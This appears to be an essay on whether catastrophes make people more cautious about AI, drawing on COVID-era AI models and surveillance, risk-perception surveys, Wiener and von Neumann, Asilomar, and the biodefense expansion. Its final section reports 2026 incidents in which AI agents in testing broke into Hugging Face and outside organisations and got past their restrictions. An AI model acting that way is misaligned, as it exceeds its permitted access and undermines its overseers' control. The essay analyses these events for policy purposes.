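| Low | 29 | 5% |

The most common faults in the studies were too few patients and poor checks of how well the model worked. In the sound studies, models were scored on how well they ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers reported scores of 0.77 to 0.93, but the scores were 0.56 to 0.78 when researchers tested the models on other patients.

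In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and kept 415 after a first screening, of which 62 were good enough to examine closely. None of the models was fit for use in hospitals. Many teams had used public collections that combined images from several sources, sometimes with duplicates, so the same image could appear in both the training and test data. Some used scans of small children as examples of patients without Covid. Suppose half the scans in a test come from infected adults and half from uninfected children. A model that only distinguishes children from adults would classify every scan correctly, but on a ward of adults it would label every patient as infected.

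These teams skipped checks that medical researchers normally make. Time pressure was the obvious reason, but the emergency and the public data also attracted AI researchers who knew little about lungs, and some doctors built models without knowing enough statistics. The standard of work could therefore fall without anyone caring less about patients' safety.

The failures did limited damage, because laboratory tests soon became common and few of the models seem to have guided much treatment. Regulators and researchers also became more cautious again. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an emergency policy that had let companies sell some image-reading software without the usual clearance. In 2024 an international group of researchers published TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models. The usual checks also confirmed one AI success. In February 2020 researchers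 at BenevolentAI, using its software, proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Doctors then tested it in large randomised trials, as regulators required for vaccines, and found that it reduced deaths.

### Which surveillance powers lapsed

Governments also used phones and cameras to find people who might spread the virus. Many of these systems used little AI, but they show what happens to digital powers that governments justify with an emergency.

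| Place | Power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | An app sent users' locations to a central database | The authorities stopped it in June 2020, after the data regulator objected, and deleted the data |
| Israel | The security service tracked phones to find people who had been near someone infected | The Supreme Court restricted it in March 2021, and it returned only briefly that winter |
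| Singapore | An app and a wearable token recorded who had been near whom | A 2021 law let police use the records only for serious crimes, and the scheme closed in 2023 |
| England and Wales | An app stored contacts on users' own phones | It closed in April 2023 |
| China | A coloured code decided who could travel or enter buildings | The national travel tracker ended in December 2022 |
| Moscow | Cameras with face recognition caught people who broke quarantine | The cameras stayed, and police used them to find protesters |

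Most of the systems built for the pandemic were gone by mid-2023, which is encouraging. But some officials had already used them for other purposes. Singapore's government had promised to use its contact-tracing records only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain them. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,000 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. The officials' superiors later punished them.

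The outcome depended more on each country's institutions than on how frightened people were. Norway had an independent regulator and Israel had a court that could restrain the security service, while Moscow's police had wanted the cameras before the virus arrived. South Korea had given its health officials access to phone and card records after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. A warning event can therefore lead a government to expand its powers as well as to take precautions.

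Israel used phone data to track people during both the pandemic and the war in Gaza. In the pandemic, citizens could learn that the security service had tracked them, because they received a message ordering them into quarantine, and they could challenge the practice in court. In Gaza, the army tracked people, and Human Rights Watch found that military publications described shared chat groups and frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of belonging to an armed group, though people in a war zone change phones and addresses for many reasons. Those marked by the army's Lavender system did not know it, so they could not point out a mistake.

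## Does alarm about one danger carry over to another?

People seldom feared AI in these emergencies. Gunmen, an invading army and a virus did the harm, and people turned to AI for help against them. Likewise, survivors of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would probably have good reason to fear missiles or germs but no new reason to fear AI. They would handle it more carefully only if their alarm about those dangers spread to AI, which had not yet hurt them.

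### Why alarm might spread, and why it might not

Fear of one danger can carry over to others. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read accounts of a death from one cause, which led them to judge many other causes of death to be more common. Psychologists call this affect generalization.

Alarm can also spread for a good reason, because a catastrophe is evidence about the people in charge. As an invented example, suppose survivors had thought it equally likely that the great powers managed dangerous technology well or badly. Good managers would have had a 1 percent chance of stumbling into a nuclear war, and bad ones 10 percent. After a war, survivors should put the chance that the powers are good managers at about 9 percent. If good managers have a 2 percent chance of causing an AI disaster and bad ones 20 percent, the survivors' estimate of that danger should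 rise from 11 to about 18 percent, even if the war had nothing to do with AI. A virus that came from a wild animal would be weaker evidence, since it can strike well-run countries too.

Institutions sometimes extend a warning from one danger to the next. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began by warning about the bomb, started considering climate change when setting its Doomsday Clock in 2007, and has since added AI. Pugwash moved from nuclear to biological weapons much sooner. Many people have also heard AI mentioned alongside the other dangers. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 percent of American voters in a poll that July agreed with it, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates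 in a 2024 survey. Agreeing with a sentence takes little effort, but people who had lived through one of the three dangers might take the others more seriously.

A government busy with food, burns and fallout has little time for AI. People also tend to learn about the particular thing that hurt them, as Beckstead argued. And the remedies they want can involve other dangerous technologies. They would want early warning and missile defence after a missile attack, and new vaccines quickly after a pandemic. AI might help with all of these, so fear of one danger could make AI more attractive.

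### What happens to other worries after a disaster

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one worry grows, others shrink. Surveys taken in Japan before and after the earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 allow a test of this idea. *The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* (Nakayachi and Nagaya, 2016) compared national surveys from January 2008, January 2012 and February 2015. Each time, a new random sample of more than 1,000 adults rated their anxiety about 51 hazards from 0 to 5.

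| Hazard | 2008 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant accident | 3.34 | 4.10 | 3.64 |
| Earthquake | 3.99 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| New infectious disease | 3.76 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| Genetically modified organisms | 3.09 | 2.73 | 2.74 |
| Nanotechnology | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.27 |

Ten months after the disaster, anxiety had risen for only three hazards: nuclear accidents, earthquakes and a crisis in the national pension plan. It had fallen for 27 others and had not clearly changed for the remaining 21. The 27 included genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology, even though Japanese people had recently watched engineers lose control of a nuclear plant.

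By 2015 anxiety about earthquakes had fallen back to its old level. If people had a fixed pool of worry, their other worries should then have returned, but most stayed low. Nakayachi and Nagaya think that a disaster can suddenly push other worries aside, but that the slow return of calm does not bring them back. Some of the decline may also have had other causes, since the 2008 survey followed a year of scandals in Japan over mislabelled food, and several of the largest drops were in worries about food.

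Researchers who studied this during Covid-19 mostly looked at climate change, because surveys had asked about it for years. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, the residents considered climate change as serious as before, and on the fourth the drop was tiny. During lockdown, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 percent chose Covid. But people tweeted about climate change much less. The word "climate" appeared in about 0.15 percent of British tweets with a location before the pandemic and 0.06 percent afterwards.

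Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues conclude that attention is limited, but that the evidence for a limit on worry is weak.

This distinction matters for AI because caution depends on attention as well as belief. Someone has to write the rules, hire the inspectors and read the test results. Survivors could still believe that advanced AI was dangerous while nobody in government worked on reducing the risk.

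Worry does not hold steady in every study. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* that residents of Nanjing, China, considered air pollution less of a risk to their health in 2022 than in 2018 and 2019. The air had become cleaner and trust in the government's ability to control pollution had grown, but neither change statistically explained the drop in concern. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and the first was conducted face to face and the second online, which can affect the answers. War may also reduce worry about other dangers more than a pandemic does. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the overall evidence mixed but cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

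Climate change may be a poor guide to AI because people had worried about it for decades. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of the pool of worry in Britain. Worry about a less familiar danger might be easier to push aside, as worry about nanotechnology was in Japan. None of these studies found that a disaster made people much more afraid of an unrelated technology.

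### Wiener and von Neumann

These surveys covered ordinary people, but the people who decide how to build AI would mostly be officials and experts. The closest historical case involves two mathematicians who helped found the study of computing and automatic control. Both worked for the American war effort, and they drew opposite conclusions from it.

In September 1940, Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, asking for useful work "during the emergency" (Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He spent the next few years on a device to predict the path of an enemy aircraft so that gunners could hit it. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime report.

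Wiener refused to give the company the report, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and that the atomic scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would not protect American ones, and he did not expect to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse. He admitted that his refusal was largely symbolic, because the company could get the report from the government.

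Wiener's alarm had thus spread from the bomb, which he had not worked on, to missiles, which his own mathematics could help to guide. The magazine's editor presented his indignation as typical of many American scientists. In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) argued the opposite, that most scientists were content with their new prestige and higher salaries. Fenwick had a political motive but was probably closer to the truth. By the end of the 1940s the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all the federal money for physical science in American universities, and few scientists turned it down.

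Thirteen years later, Wiener (1960) published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a warning that AI researchers still quote. He argued that a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because it may act too fast for anyone to understand it in time. His evidence was a checkers program that learned to beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also described a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it months earlier. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

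He applied the argument to nuclear war. Engineers could not use real nuclear wars to train a machine to decide when to launch missiles, because humanity would be gone before there were enough of them. They would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

By his own account, Wiener was concerned about intelligent machines before Hiroshima. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that he had long seen the fast computer as an ideal "central nervous system" for automatic machinery and had recognised its power for good and evil well before Nagasaki. The bomb probably gave him a reason to speak out and a vivid example, as it did for the Chicago scientists who had written their warnings before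 it fell.

John von Neumann was at least as well informed. He helped design the explosive lenses of the Nagasaki bomb and sat on the committee that recommended targets. After the war he supported the hydrogen bomb, and his computer in Princeton ran calculations for it. He favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it built up its own arsenal. In 1954 a committee he chaired urged the United States to speed up its development of long-range missiles, and the next year he joined the Atomic Energy Commission. He had grown up in Budapest, and his family had fled a short-lived Communist government there in 1919.

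In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann warned that inventions were outgrowing the countries that used them and that deliberate control of the climate might be as disruptive as nuclear weapons. But he also wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and thought it was hopeless to ban dangerous lines of research, because useful and harmful knowledge are too closely bound together.

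Alarm had therefore spread beyond the bomb in both men, but only Wiener became more cautious. Von Neumann thought that others would build whatever could be built, so he wanted the United States to have it first. Two men are weak evidence, especially as historians paired them because they disagreed. But von Neumann advised generals and presidents until he died in 1957, while Wiener had given up military work and with it most of his influence on military policy. If a catastrophe led the most alarmed AI researchers to refuse government work, those who stayed would be less cautious on average, even if no individual had become less cautious.

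### What biologists took from the physicists

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into bacteria of a kind found in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Pollack told the journal Science that biologists were in "a pre-Hiroshima situation". In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that joined genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

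They agreed to resume most of the work and to match the precautions to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not yet do the most dangerous ones. The American government based its 1976 rules on these recommendations, then relaxed the rules over the following years as the danger proved smaller than people had feared.

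The organisers knew what had happened to the physicists, and Pollack's remark suggests that they wanted to act before their own Hiroshima. The pause also had a precedent. In 1939 Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing their work on fission, but the plan collapsed when Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, whereas the biologists' pause held. The biologists followed only part of the physicists' example, however. The physicists had gone to Washington to argue about war and government, but the Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was expanding its secret weapons programme.

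Caution was also easier for the biologists. The pause lasted about seven months, and no country expected to lose a war because of it. They also had selfish reasons to act. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many biologists feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not write their own. Asilomar shows that a lesson can pass from one science to another over thirty years and reach people who knew the original disaster mostly from reading about it. That is encouraging if AI development is interrupted for a long time. But the biologists acted because of a specific worry about their own experiments, and the physicists' history influenced how they responded.

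AI researchers in turn copied the biologists. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technology, brought many of them to Asilomar, where they endorsed 23 principles. One principle asked development teams to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety, but unlike the biologists, the AI researchers did not pause any of their work.

### More laboratories after the anthrax letters

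A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. This was a small warning event about biological weapons, and Americans could learn from it without extending their alarm to another technology.

US government spending on civilian biological defence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to around $4 billion in 2002. Much of the money went to research on the germs an attacker might use. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No agency was responsible for tracking the total number of these laboratories.

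More laboratories mean more places where something can go wrong. If each had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of a serious escape each year, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be about 34 percent with 415 laboratories and 74 percent with 1,362. Each laboratory would have to become more than three times as safe to keep the total risk the same.

The government did tighten the rules for individual laboratories, with new laws that required background checks for people who handled the most dangerous germs and made many more laboratories register. But in 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender had been Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review in 2011 found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the Bureau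 was right, the danger had come from inside the defence programme, which the government had made much larger in response.

Fear of a pandemic has also led scientists to take risks. In 2011 two research groups, both with American government money, reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether nature could produce such a strain. After a public outcry, flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year, and from 2014 to 2017 the American government stopped paying for similar experiments. Survivors of a pandemic might take risks with AI for the same reason. A system good enough to design a vaccine in days might also help someone design a virus, and a frightened government could easily decide that it needed the system anyway.

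### If AI had a part in the catastrophe

If AI had helped to cause the catastrophe, alarm would not have to carry over from another danger. The online essay *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* suggests that seeing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in ruins made nuclear war less likely, and that an AI disaster that people survived might likewise convince politicians that the danger is real. The essay presents this as a guess, without research behind it.

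The guess about nuclear weapons is plausible, since nobody has used one in war since 1945. The memory of Hiroshima may have discouraged leaders from using the bomb, but the nuclear powers kept building more and had about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. With AI, building the technology and holding back from using it would not be enough. A warhead does nothing until someone launches it, whereas an advanced AI that escaped human control could be dangerous as soon as its makers started running it, perhaps even during testing.

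Nuclear power after Fukushima is a better example of a technology that lost support because of its own accident. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its reactors out of service, and it replaced much of the lost electricity with expensive imported gas. Germany shut eight reactors within months and closed the last three in 2023. Both countries gave up something valuable, so their caution was real. But China resumed approving new reactors in 2012 after a pause, and the United States licensed new ones that year. Germany and Japan could give up nuclear electricity without giving any rival a military advantage, which might not be true of giving up AI.

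Blame for a war would also be harder to settle than blame for a nuclear accident. If an AI in a warning system mistook a weather rocket for an attack, an officer trusted it, and a president launched missiles, survivors could blame the AI and restrict such systems. They could also blame the officer and train the next one better, or blame the country whose missiles hit them and build a stronger AI to prevent another attack. Governments that had fought each other would have strong reason to blame the other side.

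### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies have already had warning events of their own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. These incidents showed that companies could lose control of their systems, but they did limited damage and left time to respond.

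| Response | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Most training and testing of its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards |
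| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, both published in 2026, describe the August steps. Associated Press reported the September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

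Judged by conduct, this was caution, because at each step a company voluntarily delayed its own work while its competitors kept working. But the early pauses were short, and the September pause came after another OpenAI agent had got past its restrictions, so the August safeguards had not been enough.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The other two need rivals to take part, and a company that slowed down alone would mostly be giving up its lead.

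President Trump drew a different lesson. In June he had ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. On 29 September, even though the Hugging Face breach had happened since then, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to Associated Press, and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction from the June order.

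Under the accord, the companies are to monitor their models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors make sure that problems are fixed. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use fears about safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His concern is reasonable, since the companies that ask for caution are also the ones that can best afford to comply, but a company that shelves its own product gives up revenue too.

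Work on the accord continued into December. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories and set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too.

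The controls still mostly address what went wrong in 2026, and they emphasize keeping models out of computer systems they aren't authorized to enter. But the December statement also covers the "alignment" of models in critical areas, so officials and companies have extended the lesson somewhat beyond hacking. They have not extended it to the speed of development. The accord lets a company train the most powerful system it can, as long as it checks its own work and hires someone to review those checks.
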